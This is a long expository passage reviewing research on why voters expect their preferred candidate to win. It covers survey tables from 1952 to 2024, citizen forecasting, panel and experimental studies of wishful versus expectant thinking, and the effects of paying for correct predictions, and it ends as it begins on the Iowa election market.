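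| Election | Democratic voters who expected the Democrat to win | Republican voters who expected the Republican to win | All voters who expected their own candidate to win | Gap between the parties, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952: Eisenhower (R) beat Stevenson (D) | 81.4% | 85.9% | 84% | 67 |
| 1956: Eisenhower (R) beat Stevenson (D) | 54.6% | 97.6% | 80% | 52 |
| 1960: Kennedy (D) beat Nixon (R) | 78.4% | 84.2% | 81% | 63 |
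| 1964: Johnson (D) beat Goldwater (R) | 98.6% | 30.5% | 81% | 29 |
| 1968: Nixon (R) beat Humphrey (D) | 62.5% | 95.4% | 81% | 58 |
| 1972: Nixon (R) beat McGovern (D) | 24.7% | 99.6% | 77% | 24 |
| 1976: Carter (D) beat Ford (R) | 84.2% | 80.6% | 82% | 65 |
| 1980: Reagan (R) beat Carter (D) | 87.0% | 80.4% | 84% | 67 |
| 1984: Reagan (R) beat Mondale (D) | 28.8% | 99.0% | 71% | 28 |
| 1988: Bush (R) beat Dukakis (D) | 51.7% | 94.2% | 74% | 46 |
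| 1992: Clinton (D) beat Bush (R) | 87.5% | 69.0% | 80% | 57 |
| 1996: Clinton (D) beat Dole (R) | 99.1% | 25.6% | 72% | 25 |

The last column is the share of Democratic voters who expected the Democrat to win, minus the share of Republican voters who did. It would be zero if people's wishes and expectations were unrelated, and 100 if everyone expected their own candidate to win.

Forsythe and colleagues swap the two parties' 1980 percentages in their text, but their table is right. Uhlaner and Grofman (1986) analysed the same 1980 survey in *The Race May Be Close But My Horse Is Going to Win*. They found that about 80% of Carter's supporters expected Carter to win, 12% expected Reagan to win and the rest did not know. Among supporters who named a winner, 87% of Carter's and 80% of Reagan's expected their own candidate to win.

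About four voters in five expected their own candidate to win, but that average understates how much landslides weaken the link between preference and expectation. In 1964, about 74% of the people surveyed planned to vote for Johnson, so even if everyone had expected him to win, 74% would have expected their own candidate to win. The actual figure was 81%. The change is clearer in the gap between the two parties' supporters in the share expecting a given candidate to win, which was 67 points in 1952 and 1980 but between 24 and 29 points in 1964, 1972, 1984 and 1996.

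Even then, the losing candidate's supporters were more likely than the winner's to expect him to win. In 1964, 30% of Goldwater's supporters thought he would win, compared with 1% of Johnson's. In 1984, 29% of Mondale's supporters and 1% of Reagan's expected Mondale to win. In 1996, a quarter of Dole's supporters and about 1% of Clinton's expected Dole to win.

Supporters' hopes seem to depend more on how the race looks beforehand than on the final margin. Reagan won comfortably in 1980, but the Gallup poll had shown a tie in mid-September and Carter ahead in mid-October, so both sides had some reason for hope. Hoover's supporters in 1932 were far more hopeful than Goldwater's in 1964, probably in part because there were no scientific national polls to discourage them. Supporters of candidates with no real chance rarely expect them to win. Of the 120 people in the 1980 survey who preferred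 John Anderson, an independent, only about 4% thought he would win.

Voters' forecasts also respond to local conditions. Uhlaner and Grofman compared states that turned out close with states that Reagan won by more than ten points. Among Carter's supporters who later said they had voted, 20% in the close states expected Reagan to carry their state, compared with 45% in the states he won easily. Among Reagan's supporters, 40% in the close states expected Carter to carry their state, compared with 13% in the others. But each side's forecasts of the national result were nearly the same in both groups of states.

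### Asking for a probability

Asking people who will win does not show how sure they are, because a voter who gives a candidate a 51% chance and one who gives the same candidate a 95% chance both name the same winner. Delavande and Manski (2011), in *Candidate Preferences and Expectations of Election Outcomes*, therefore asked for percentages. Members of an internet panel run by the research organisation RAND said how likely they were to vote for each candidate and how likely each candidate was to win. The table shows the average chance of winning that people gave the Democrat, grouped by how likely they were to vote for the Democrat. All the answers come from September surveys.

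| Election | 0% likely to vote for the Democrat | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2008 (Obama) | 40% | 43% | 51% | 61% | 65% |
| Governors of 12 states, 2010 | 32% | 37% | 48% | 59% | 63% |
| Senator for California, 2010 (Boxer) | 44% | 48% | 55% | 62% | 65% |

Committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 points in their forecasts. The link between preference and forecast was similar among men and women, white and non-white people, and people with more and less schooling. The panel had too many white, female and college-educated members to represent the electorate, but this probably matters little given that similarity.

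The average probability forecasts are much less extreme than the yes-or-no answers. People certain to vote against Obama gave him a 40% chance on average, but many of them would have named his opponent, John McCain, if asked simply who would win.

Delavande and Manski had expected people's forecasts to differ little, or at least not along party lines, since newspapers and television constantly reported the same polls. They concluded instead that Americans "inhabit disparate perceptual worlds, each to their own liking". By the end of October 2008, when the polls had moved toward Obama, the median answer had risen from 45% to 50% among people certain to vote against him and from 60% to 80% among people certain to vote for him. Both groups had moved in the direction of the polls, but the gap between them had doubled from 15 to 30 percentage points.

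Because the panel interviewed the same people repeatedly, Delavande and Manski could also track changes within a person. When someone became ten percentage points more likely to vote for the Democrat, her estimate of the Democrat's chance of winning rose by about two to two and a half points on average. The link therefore can't come only from fixed differences between Democrats and Republicans, such as where they live. This does not show whether changes in preference caused changes in forecasts or the reverse.

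### The 2020 and 2024 elections

Recent surveys have found a stronger link between voters' preferences and their forecasts than any in the older series. The University of Texas at Austin's *Republicans and Democrats Expect Their Candidate to Win* (2020) reported that 87% of Democrats expected Joe Biden to win and 84% of Republicans expected Donald Trump to win. The economist Olivier Coibion, who led the survey, said the two groups were not simply each expecting a narrow victory.

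Bright Line Watch, a project that monitors American democracy, surveyed 2,750 people between 25 September and 8 October 2024. Its *America Confronts the State of Its Politics in 2024* (2024) reports that 90% of Democrats expected Kamala Harris to win and 87% of Republicans expected Trump to win. This 77-point gap is ten points wider than in 1952 or 1980. The 2024 figures cover people who identify with or lean toward a party, while the earlier ones cover people who planned to vote for its candidate. The different definitions should matter little, since over 90% of the partisans who planned to vote in 2024 intended to support their own party's candidate.

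Voters have also become more likely to expect their own candidate to win easily. Both the 1980 and 2024 surveys asked whether the race would be close or one candidate would win by "quite a bit". In 1980, 15% of Carter's supporters and 14% of Reagan's thought their own candidate would win by quite a bit. In 2024, 28% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans did, although the polls showed a very close race. Bright Line Watch warns that such voters may be especially ready to believe claims of fraud if their candidate loses.

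*Partisan Wishful Thinking in Polarized Times*, a preprint, concludes that nine in ten voters now expect their preferred candidate to win, up sharply from two decades ago. The older surveys support the claim of a rise. In 2004, about 68% of respondents expected George W. Bush to win, but only 49% planned to vote for him. So at least 19% planned to vote for John Kerry but expected Bush to win, which means at most 81% expected their own candidate to win.

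Still, the size of the rise depends on the starting year. The share was already 84% in 1952 and 1980. It was much lower in 1984 and 1996, when one candidate was far ahead. Recent elections have been close, so part of the increase since the 1990s may reflect closer races.

The preprint attributes much of the rest to growing dislike of the other party. It uses repeated interviews with the same Americans between 2016 and 2024 to argue that this dislike probably causes people to expect their own party to win. Surveys going back to 1980 suggest that it can explain a sizable share of the increase over time. Repeated interviews are better evidence than a single survey because researchers can see whether a person's hostility and expectations change together. But hostility isn't randomly assigned, and a heated campaign or a partisan news channel could raise both.

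Confidence in victory may also increase hostility toward the other party. In elections from 1996 to 2024, people on the losing side who had been more confident of winning disliked the other party more afterwards, even accounting for their earlier attitudes. Hostility and confidence could then reinforce each other from one election to the next.

The best evidence from probabilities in 2024 comes from 6,000 interviews between late August and early October. Polarization Research Lab's *Partisan Animosity and America* (2024) reports these median answers:

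| | Chance that Harris wins | Chance that Trump wins |
|---|---|---|
| Median Democrat | 65% | 46% |
| Median Republican | 40% | 70% |

People who strongly preferred their own party to the other were about 20% more confident of victory than people who felt the same about both. This fits the preprint's argument, though a single survey cannot show whether the preference or the confidence came first.

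The parties' medians differ by about 25 points, close to the gap Delavande and Manski found in 2008. The comparison is rough because their figure covers only people certain of their vote, who should disagree the most. The typical partisan in 2024 was only moderately confident, so the figure of nine in ten makes partisans sound much surer than they are. A fairly small increase in confidence could have produced much of the recent rise in yes-or-no forecasts.

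### Other countries and politicians

Two-party American contests are unusually easy to summarise. In Germany, several parties win seats in parliament and some then negotiate a coalition, so voters may have to guess who will govern even after the votes are counted. Uhlaner and Grofman cite 1984 work by Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann that found the link between voters' preferences and their forecasts in Germany too.

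Barnfield (2025) distinguishes between a gap in partisans' forecasts that stays constant throughout a campaign and one that grows as the campaign goes on. Many explanations of wishful thinking assume that the gap grows because partisans collect and interpret new information differently. A single survey can find a gap but can't show whether it is growing.

Politicians are a useful comparison because they often see private polls and have professional reasons to forecast accurately. If their forecasts favor their own side as much as voters' forecasts do, a lack of information is unlikely to be the main cause of the bias. Uhlaner and Grofman had only anecdotal evidence that candidates overestimate how many voters share their views. Mongrain, Kuraishi and Soontjens (2026) studied the expectations of voters and politicians together in *Wishful thinking in mass–elite electoral expectations*.

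### Why biased forecasts can still pick the winner

Although most people expect their own side to win, the majority answer to "Who will win?" is often right. Using such answers to predict elections is called *citizen forecasting*. Rothschild and Wolfers (2012) tested it in *Forecasting Elections* by comparing two forecasts from the same American National Election Studies respondents, one based on whom most planned to vote for and one based on whom most expected to win.

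| | Winner correctly picked by voting plans | Winner correctly picked by expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential elections, 1952–2008 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Presidential races in single states, 1952–2008 | 239 of 345 | 279 of 345 |

Fifteen elections are too few to show which method is more accurate, but the difference across the state races is too large to be due to chance. When the two questions pointed to different winners in a state, the candidate respondents expected to win did so about three times in four.

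One reason voters' combined forecasts can be accurate is that the two sides' biases run in opposite directions, so averaging them removes much of the bias and keeps the information both sides share. In 1988, 94% of George H. W. Bush's supporters expected him to win. Of Michael Dukakis's supporters, 52% expected Dukakis to win and 48% expected Bush to win. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so about 72% of all respondents expected Bush to win, and he did. Both candidates' supporters were too hopeful on average, but Dukakis's supporters were less hopeful because they could see he was behind.

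A second reason is that each forecast contains information about several voters. A woman who says whom she will vote for reports one vote, but when she says who will win, she also draws on what she knows about her family, friends and colleagues. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate from the accuracy of people's answers that each forecast is about as informative as a random poll of eleven people, including the respondent. Because friends tend to vote alike, it would take about twenty of them to provide that much information.

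Asking voters who they expect to win, rather than how they plan to vote, helps most when a survey is small. Rothschild and Wolfers had only 38 respondents per state on average, and a poll of 38 people's voting plans has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. If each respondent in effect reports on eleven people, the survey covers about 400. The true gain is smaller, because a yes-or-no answer shows only whether a person's estimate is above or below 50%, but the larger effective sample explains why asking about expectations worked better.

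Averaging voters' forecasts cannot remove errors they all share, such as those caused by relying on the same misleading poll. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that very little of the variation in people's forecasts comes from information that all voters share, which supports averaging. However, voters' expectations are less accurate long before an election. In a separate collection of polls from several countries, expectations picked the winner 83% of the time in the last 90 days before an election, compared with 76% for voting plans. More than 180 days before, they did so only 48% of the time, compared with 63% for voting plans.

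The results also varied by country, though each figure covers only a few elections. In 36 Australian polls taken in the last 90 days before three elections, voters' expectations were right in 89% of polls and their voting plans in 42%. In 20 British polls, voting plans did slightly better, at 90% against 85% for expectations.

Averaging also works less well if one side is more hopeful than the other or makes up too much of the sample. Rothschild and Wolfers show that researchers can correct for this if they know how far each side's expectations usually lean. In their state data, Democratic voters were about 20 points more likely than the whole population to expect the Democrat to win, and Republican voters about 11 points less likely. After subtracting the usual lean, they got accurate forecasts even from samples made up entirely of one party's supporters. If partisans have become more hopeful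 since then, a correction based on those elections would be too small.

*Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* (2012) analyses the probabilities that more than 19,000 people gave for state results. Partisans gave their own candidate higher chances, but this tendency was weaker among people who were educated or comfortable with numbers. The average forecast was more accurate than those of Intrade, a betting market, and FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecast elections from polls.

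Voters' forecasts were less accurate in 2024. In Bright Line Watch's survey, 52% expected Harris to win and 48% expected Trump, who won. With 2,750 respondents, the margin of error is about two points, so it is barely clear which candidate most people expected to win. In surveys from spring 2024, more people expected Trump to win than Biden, but the accuracy of those forecasts can't be checked because Biden withdrew in July.

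A near-even split in voters' expectations is best read as a forecast of a close race, and the 2024 race was close. Expectations were also nearly even in the three presidential elections that Rothschild and Wolfers count as misses, with 45% to 47% of respondents expecting the eventual winner. The results in 1960 and 2000 were extremely close, but the 1980 result was not, so an even split can also mean that voters haven't noticed, or that the polls haven't shown, which way the election is going.

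## Whether preferences cause voters' forecasts

In 2024, about nine in ten American partisans expected their own candidate to win. Wanting that candidate to win is only one possible reason why they expected this, and researchers have tried to rule out the others by following the same voters over time and by showing voters new evidence.

### Other reasons to expect one's own side to win

Some voters may come to support a candidate because they think he will win, which political scientists call a *bandwagon effect*.

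Voters may also overestimate how many people share their views, a tendency that Ross, Greene and House described in 1977 as the *false consensus effect*. In *Partisan mathematical processing of political polling statistics*, Niemi, Woodring and colleagues (2019) asked online participants to predict the popular vote before the 2012 election. Barack Obama's supporters gave him 57% on average, and Mitt Romney's supporters gave Obama 47%. Obama received 51%. Niemi and colleagues treat false consensus as a kind of wishful thinking, but people could also overestimate support for an opinion they have no wish to see spread, because their own opinions and those of their friends come to mind first.

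Supporters of rival candidates may also follow different news outlets, or disagree about how events that could still change the race will turn out. Uhlaner and Grofman suggest that in early 1984, a supporter of Ronald Reagan might have expected his policy in Central America to succeed and win him votes, while a supporter of Walter Mondale expected it to end in disaster. Each would then expect their own candidate to win because of a judgment about foreign policy, which might also be why they supported that candidate.

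### What like-minded friends could explain

Uhlaner and Grofman built a simple model to show how much friends could affect voters' forecasts. Voters in the model have no wish to believe anything in particular. Each one counts her own vote and those of a few other people, and predicts that whoever has the majority among them will win the election.

The table applies this rule to a tied race. In the middle column, she meets people at random, and in the last column, each person she knows has a 60% chance of sharing her vote.

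| People counted, including herself | Voters who expect their own candidate to win, if contacts are random | The same, if each contact has a 60% chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% |
| 11 | 62% | 83% |
| 19 | 59% | 87% |

A voter might forecast an election by counting her own vote and the votes of people she knows. If those people are a random sample, the link between her preference and her forecast weakens as she counts more of them, because her own vote matters less. If they are slightly like-minded friends, the share of such voters who expect their preferred candidate to win stays above 80%, about the level that surveys found in close American elections from 1952 to 1980. Like-minded friends could therefore explain the whole link if voters had no other information, but most voters also hear about polls.

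To test the model, Uhlaner and Grofman sorted congressional districts into seven groups by Jimmy Carter's share of the two-party vote and compared the 1980 forecasts of people in each group. Where he did worst, with 26% of the vote, 42% of respondents who named a major-party winner expected him to win nationally. Where he did best, with 78%, the figure was 75%. The share who expected him to win their state followed the local vote more closely, rising from 21% to 79%.

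Uhlaner and Grofman consider this consistent with voters learning from like-minded contacts. But the same pattern would appear if every voter predicted that her preferred candidate would win, because districts with more Carter voters would contain more people predicting a Carter victory. Uhlaner and Grofman acknowledge that in their model, a voter whose only contact is herself is indistinguishable from a wishful thinker. Their comparison among supporters of the same candidate is more useful. Carter's supporters were much more willing to concede their state where Reagan was strong, which shows that local information matters. But in close states, each side's supporters tended to expect their own candidate to win.

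Uhlaner and Grofman also checked whether news could explain the link between voters' preferences and their forecasts. The link hardly changed when they accounted for how closely people followed the media or for which candidate people thought was ahead in the polls. The second check is weak, because Reagan's supporters may have believed that he led the polls partly because they wanted him to. Better-educated voters made more moderate forecasts, as they would if they relied less on friends. A proper test of the friends explanation would require interviews with the friends too, which Uhlaner and Grofman did not have.

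### Following the same voters through a campaign

Repeated interviews can help show whether the preference or the forecast came first. Krizan, Miller and Johar (2010), in *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, questioned uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the election. Uncommitted voters suit this purpose because their preferences and forecasts can still change.

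Researchers usually analyse such a panel with two equations:

next forecast = *a* × current forecast + *b* × current preference

next preference = *c* × current preference + *d* × current forecast

*b* is positive if, among students who all give Obama a 60% chance today, those who like him more tend to be more confident a week later that he will win, as wishful thinking predicts. *d* is positive if, among students who like Obama equally today, those who think he is more likely to win tend to like him more a week later, which is the bandwagon effect. If the model left out the current value of whatever it predicts, a link that existed before the first interview would look like a new influence.

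Krizan and colleagues found that preferences shaped later forecasts, but forecasts did not shape later preferences. The effect was stronger among people who identified more strongly with their party. It also held after accounting for how popular participants thought the candidates were in general, which makes false consensus a less likely explanation. How much people's expectations had risen also predicted how disappointed they were by the result, even after allowing for whom they preferred. This suggests that they believed their forecasts, since forecasts made only to show support would not have affected their disappointment.

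This is better evidence than a single survey, but it does not prove that preferences caused the forecasts. A student who joins a group of Obama supporters may quickly come to like him and only later come to think that he will win. Her preference would change first, even though her new friends caused both changes. If random error makes a student's stated forecast only a rough measure of what she thinks, her preference may also help predict her next forecast just because it carries extra information about her present opinion. Interviews spaced over a month could also miss a bandwagon effect that took place within a few days or much earlier in the campaign.

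Krizan and Kate Sweeny used a similar design in 2010 to follow Californians before a vote on Proposition 19, which would have legalised recreational marijuana. According to Iowa State University (2013), early polls suggested that the measure would pass, but several October polls suggested that it would fail. Opponents grew more confident that it would fail, while most supporters still expected it to pass. Knowing more about the measure also changed supporters' expectations less than other people's. Like-minded friends could have slowed the effect of bad news on supporters in this way, but they would have had to do so while published polls were moving against the measure.

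### Separating what voters want from what they expect

People may resist an unwelcome poll because they dislike the result or because it contradicts what they already think. These reasons usually coincide, since most voters expect their preferred candidate to win. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, separated the two reasons by recruiting many people who wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. They could do this during the 2016 election because many of Donald Trump's supporters thought Hillary Clinton would win.

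Researchers recruited 900 Americans online and kept 811 after exclusions specified in advance. Participants chose the candidate they wanted to win, then moved a slider between the two names to show who they thought would win and how sure they were. Each participant was then randomly assigned one of two short passages about national polls. One suggested that Trump would win and the other that Clinton would. Both were believable because the published polls were close and varied. Participants used the slider again after reading.

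| Wanted | Expected | People | A poll favouring Trump was | A poll favouring Clinton was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Trump | 127 | wanted and expected | unwanted and unexpected |
| Trump | Clinton | 314 | wanted but unexpected | unwanted but expected |
| Clinton | Clinton | 279 | unwanted and unexpected | wanted and expected |
| Clinton | Trump | 91 | unwanted but expected | wanted but unexpected |

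If people favour news that they like, they should shift their forecasts more toward polls with results they wanted, whether or not they expected them, but if they show confirmation bias, they should shift more toward polls with results they expected, even unwelcome ones.

People moved their forecasts further toward a poll when it favored the candidate they wanted to win. This difference accounted for about 4% of the variation in how far they moved, after Tappin and colleagues excluded the variation explained by other factors, and corresponds to roughly 0.4 standard deviations. They found no confirmation bias. People moved further toward polls that contradicted their expectations, and this difference was larger, at 9%. Much of it came from the limits of the slider, since someone already certain that Clinton will win can't become more certain when a poll agrees.

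Tappin and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 370 people who had started in the middle half of the slider. The median person in this group moved 3.1 points out of 100 toward a wanted poll and 0.7 toward an unwanted one. The median movement was 2.0 points toward an unexpected poll and 1.8 toward an expected one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's wishes therefore affected their responses, with no clear effect of their earlier beliefs, but the typical response to a single poll was small.

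At first Trump's supporters appeared much more biased than Clinton's. This too was mostly a result of the slider, because many Clinton supporters were nearly certain from the start that she would win and had no room to raise their forecasts after good news. When these nearly certain people on both sides were excluded, the two groups were biased to a similar degree.

Tappin and colleagues could randomly assign which poll participants saw, but not which candidate they wanted to win. A Trump supporter who thinks that pollsters miss many of his voters should give more weight to a poll that shows him ahead than to one that shows him behind. She would seem to favour good news even though she was following Bayes' rule. For this to explain the whole result, Clinton's supporters would have to think that polls are biased against her. That isn't impossible, as Krizan says that supporters often try to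 discredit polls they don't like, but their distrust may itself come from wanting her to win. Participants also lost nothing if they used the slider to show loyalty to their candidate instead of reporting what they believed.

### Arithmetic with invented polls

An arithmetic problem has a correct answer, so it should leave less room for bias than a forecast. Niemi and colleagues gave voters arithmetic problems based on invented polls shortly before the 2012 and 2016 elections. One problem said that residents of an unnamed county favoured Obama over Romney by 57% to 35%, and asked how many people in a random sample of 523 residents would vote for Obama. The correct answer is 298. Other participants saw the same problem with Romney ahead. Everyone had to answer quickly without a calculator.

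In 2012, supporters of both candidates underestimated the lead on average when the opponent had a large one, but were accurate when their own candidate did. In 2016, Clinton's and Trump's supporters again underestimated the opponent's lead, but they also underestimated their own candidate's.

The bias depended on whether people expected their candidate to win. Almost all of Obama's and Clinton's supporters did, so Niemi and colleagues could only compare Republicans. Among Romney voters who saw Obama ahead in 2012, the 38 who expected Romney to win underestimated Obama's lead, but the 12 who expected Obama to win did not. The same difference appeared in 2016 between the 77 Trump voters who expected him to win and the 49 who did not. The Trump voters who expected Clinton to win also underestimated Trump's large lead, so their errors went against the candidate they wanted.

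Niemi and colleagues conclude that the errors reflected "expectant thinking" more than wishful thinking. This seems to conflict with Tappin and colleagues, who found that wishes mattered and expectations did not. One explanation is that the problems were not pure arithmetic, because they asked how many people would vote for a candidate. Someone who is sure that Romney is unpopular may reasonably suspect that a poll with him 22 points ahead is wrong and lower her answer. Her expectation would then affect her estimate directly, as it should under Bayes' rule. A repeat of the experiment with new participants about ten months after the 2012 election supports this explanation. Everyone then knew that Obama had won, and supporters of both candidates underestimated Romney's lead. But this does not explain why so many people expected their own candidate to win.

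### A gap that survives the evidence

Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wishful thinking in *Wishful Thinking in Response to Events*. *Static* wishful thinking is a gap between two camps' forecasts at one moment, and *dynamic* wishful thinking is a gap that widens as new evidence arrives.

One study tested whether strong evidence widens the gap, using the German election of September 2021. After the vote, people still had to guess which parties would form a coalition. The researchers asked 2,019 people which parties would form the government, once in the two weeks before the election and again a week or two after it.

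Before the election, 11% predicted the coalition that eventually took office, which consisted of the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal FDP. Afterwards, 61% did. The table shows how much more likely people who felt most warmly toward a party were to include it in their predicted government than those who felt most coldly.

| Party | Gap before the election, in points | Gap after the election, in points |
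|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (conservative) | 54 | 36 |
| FDP | 46 | 12 |
| Greens | 44 | 16 |
| Left | 34 | 8 |
| SPD | 27 | 18 |
| AfD (far right) | 19 | 15 |

The gap shrank for every party but didn't disappear for any of them, and for the SPD and the AfD the drop could be due to chance. After the election, people also rated the chances of six coalitions from 0 to 100. They rated coalitions of the parties they liked best about 18 points higher than coalitions of the parties they liked least. The difference was still 11 points among coalitions that the news media considered realistic, after allowing for betting odds.

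Voters therefore didn't reject the evidence, and a gap between two camps doesn't prove that they did. But this finding shows less about wishful thinking than it may seem to, because strong evidence narrows a gap between forecasts whether the gap came from friends, news or hope. Suppose one voter gives the Greens an 80% chance of joining the government and another gives them 40%. After an election result that is 20 times more likely if the Greens will join than if they won't, Bayes' rule puts the two voters at about 99% and 93%, so the gap falls from 40 points to 6.

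Even if wishful thinking causes the gap, the gap should shrink after an election. In Mayraz's model of the wheat forecasts, a wish moves beliefs less when the evidence leaves less uncertainty. The German result is evidence only against the stronger claim that supporters keep their hopes despite clear evidence. Barnfield and colleagues agree that their findings do not rule out motivated reasoning. Supporters of Proposition 19 stayed hopeful as the polls turned, but polls are much weaker evidence than an election result.

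### Wishful thinking that obeys Bayes' rule

Most of these tests assume that someone who follows Bayes' rule is not thinking wishfully. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024), in *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible*, dispute this. They argue that two groups with identical starting beliefs but opposing goals can look at the same evidence, follow Bayes' rule exactly and reach opposite conclusions, because having a goal gives a person extra information in the form of feelings. Someone who feels better than she expected to (an *affective prediction error*) may take the feeling as a sign that things are going her way.

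For example, two voters who support opposing candidates each give their own a 50% chance and then watch the same debate. Both expected to feel anxious, and both are pleasantly surprised. Each thinks a pleasant surprise is 1.5 times as likely if their candidate is ahead as if that candidate is behind. If they apply Bayes' rule correctly, each should now give their own candidate a 60% chance.

The two forecasts can't both be right, because they add up to 120%. If both voters would have enjoyed the debate whoever was ahead, their feelings carry no information about the race, and a voter who understood this would have stayed at 50%. Even when feelings carry some information, they can't raise an unbiased person's forecast *on average*, provided she knows how reliable they are. Pleasant surprises would raise it on some days and disappointments would lower it on others, by amounts that cancel out.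 So if a voter's forecasts consistently lean toward the outcome she wants, she must be misjudging what her feelings mean.

The argument places the error in the evidence rather than the calculation. It explains how a careful person could be wishful without noticing, and why correct arithmetic doesn't show that a belief is unbiased. It still describes a form of wishful thinking, unlike the explanation based on like-minded friends, because the voter would have felt differently, and so believed something different, if she had wanted the other candidate to win.

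Melnikoff and Strohminger support their account with five experiments. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, tried to reproduce the reported results from the published data. They reproduced the first two experiments after rewriting part of the code, and the third in part. The findings of all three held when they put back participants whom the original analysis had excluded for inattention. They found no data for the fourth experiment and could reproduce only part of the fifth. Their checks support the calculations for the early experiments, but they didn't repeat the experiments with new people.

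### Hopeful and less hopeful supporters

*Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future* (Barnfield and Johns, 2025) found that committed supporters do not all lean about equally toward their own side in their forecasts, which suggests that a wish alone is not enough to cause a hopeful forecast. Barnfield and Johns surveyed 1,697 British adults in March 2023, when Labour had a large lead over the governing Conservatives in the polls. Participants answered political questions and completed two standard personality scales. One measured optimism, a general belief that things will turn out well. The other measured hope, which psychologists define as the belief that one can find ways to reach one's goals and has the drive to pursue them.

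Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely each party was to win a majority. Supporters of the two parties disagreed much more when they were more hopeful, but optimism made no clear difference. The most hopeful Labour supporters rated Labour's chances 5.3 points above the Conservatives', while the most hopeful Conservative supporters rated their own party's chances 1.5 points above Labour's. The least hopeful supporters of both parties thought Labour was slightly more likely to win. Barnfield and Johns suggest that hopeful people see their party's victory as a shared goal that they are helping to achieve.

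Very few people are at the bottom of the scale, however. Hope averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so a score of zero is almost four standard deviations below average. The study's estimates put the gap between the two camps' views of the race at about 3.8 points at average hope and about 2.4 points among people one standard deviation less hopeful. Wishful forecasts thus seem to be stronger among hopeful people but not limited to unusually hopeful ones. These estimates come from the 425 people in the control group and have wide margins of error. People also came to the survey with different levels of hope, so other differences between hopeful and less hopeful people could explain the pattern.

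The other participants first saw a real poll with Labour far ahead, either alone or with an expert's comment. The poll alone raised Labour's rated chances by about 0.4 points and lowered the Conservatives' by about as much. The Conservatives' rating fell further when the expert agreed with the poll, and an expert who doubted the poll cancelled its effect. Supporters of the two parties didn't clearly differ in their responses, so here too people accepted evidence against their own side.

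The poll changed forecasts most among the Labour supporters who had been least hopeful. The most hopeful already expected Labour to win and hardly changed their forecasts. Good news can therefore make a party's doubtful supporters about as optimistic as its confident ones, which would widen the average gap between the two parties' supporters even if nobody rejected any evidence.

### How voters remember their forecasts

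All these studies recorded voters' forecasts before the result. Asking people afterwards would be easier, but their memories of what they expected are unreliable, as Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*. They surveyed voters before and after three 2024 elections, in Germany, Britain and the United States, but asked only the 243 American participants to recall their earlier answers. The Americans made their predictions a week before the presidential election, and most answered the second survey a week after it.

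On a scale from 1 (definitely Harris) to 7 (definitely Trump), voters' average prediction had been 4.0, almost exactly "unsure". Afterwards they remembered it as 3.6, closer to a Harris victory. This is the reverse of *hindsight bias*, the common tendency to think one saw the result coming. Both groups made this error, Harris voters by 0.5 points and Trump voters by 0.3, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

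Boeltzig and colleagues suggest that the error helped people make sense of their feelings. Harris voters could explain their disappointment by remembering that they had been confident, and Trump voters could enjoy their victory more by remembering it as unlikely. The study did not test this explanation, which would fit almost any error in that direction. Other answers changed in a more clearly self-serving way. Trump voters rated the election about two points fairer on a seven-point scale than they had expected, and they later overestimated how fair they had expected it to be. Harris voters rated it 0.6 points less fair than they had expected.

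If the researchers had relied on memory alone, they would have overestimated how hopeful Harris voters had been about their candidate's chances and underestimated how hopeful Trump voters had been about theirs.

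## Political beliefs when correct answers are paid

Some of the optimism in voters' unpaid forecasts may be a show of party loyalty rather than sincere belief. Researchers have tested this by paying for correct predictions and by studying people who bet their own money on elections. They have also paid people for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between the parties shrinks more on those questions than on forecasts.

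### A dollar for naming the next president

On 2 November 2020, the day before the presidential election, researchers surveyed 345 Americans online. Each received $1 for taking part and could earn another $1 by correctly predicting the winner. Of those who preferred Donald Trump, 81.8% predicted that he would win, and of those who preferred Joe Biden, 86.1% predicted that he would. In the unpaid University of Texas survey that year, the figures were 84% and 87%. The comparison is loose because the samples differ and the researchers had no unpaid group of their own, but it gives no sign that the bonus made partisans much less hopeful.

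A $1 reward for a correct answer is a weak test of whether people report what they really believe, though. A Trump supporter who privately gave Trump a 40% chance of winning would lose only 20 cents on average by predicting his victory.

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias. Before predicting, about a third of the participants read instructions to imagine someone with a different voting preference and see the world through that person's eyes. Another third read the same instructions and also said whom that person would expect to win. The first version had clearly weakened the link between preference and prediction in two studies about the 2016 election (Rose and Aspiras, 2020). In 2020 neither version had a detectable effect. The study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original, and its results suggest that any real effect was less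 than a third of that size.

The bonus may explain the difference. Rose and Aspiras did not pay for accuracy, so their participants may have given more balanced answers because they sensed that the researchers wanted them. Participants who were paid for accuracy had a reason not to do this. But the two elections also differed in many ways, and neither study varied the payment. In an earlier experiment, Markman and Hirt (2002) had some participants write about one team winning an upcoming college football game. This changed the expectations of people who supported neither team, but it did not weaken the link between fans' preferences and their expectations.

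Among participants asked to predict from the other side's point of view, 93% of Biden supporters said that a Trump supporter would predict a Trump victory, and 74% of Trump supporters said that a Biden supporter would predict a Biden victory. Yet these participants went on to predict a win for their own side about as often as everyone else. Psychologists call noticing bias in others but not in oneself the *bias blind spot*. Some participants may have thought that their opponents were merely badly informed, but they could have asked whether they were badly informed themselves.

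### Betting on vote shares

In an election market, people back their forecasts with their own money, often for months. The University of Iowa opened the first modern one in June 1988, on the presidential race between George H. W. Bush and Michael Dukakis. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues analysed its records in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*. The market's 192 traders came from the university and invested $4,967 in all, about $26 each.

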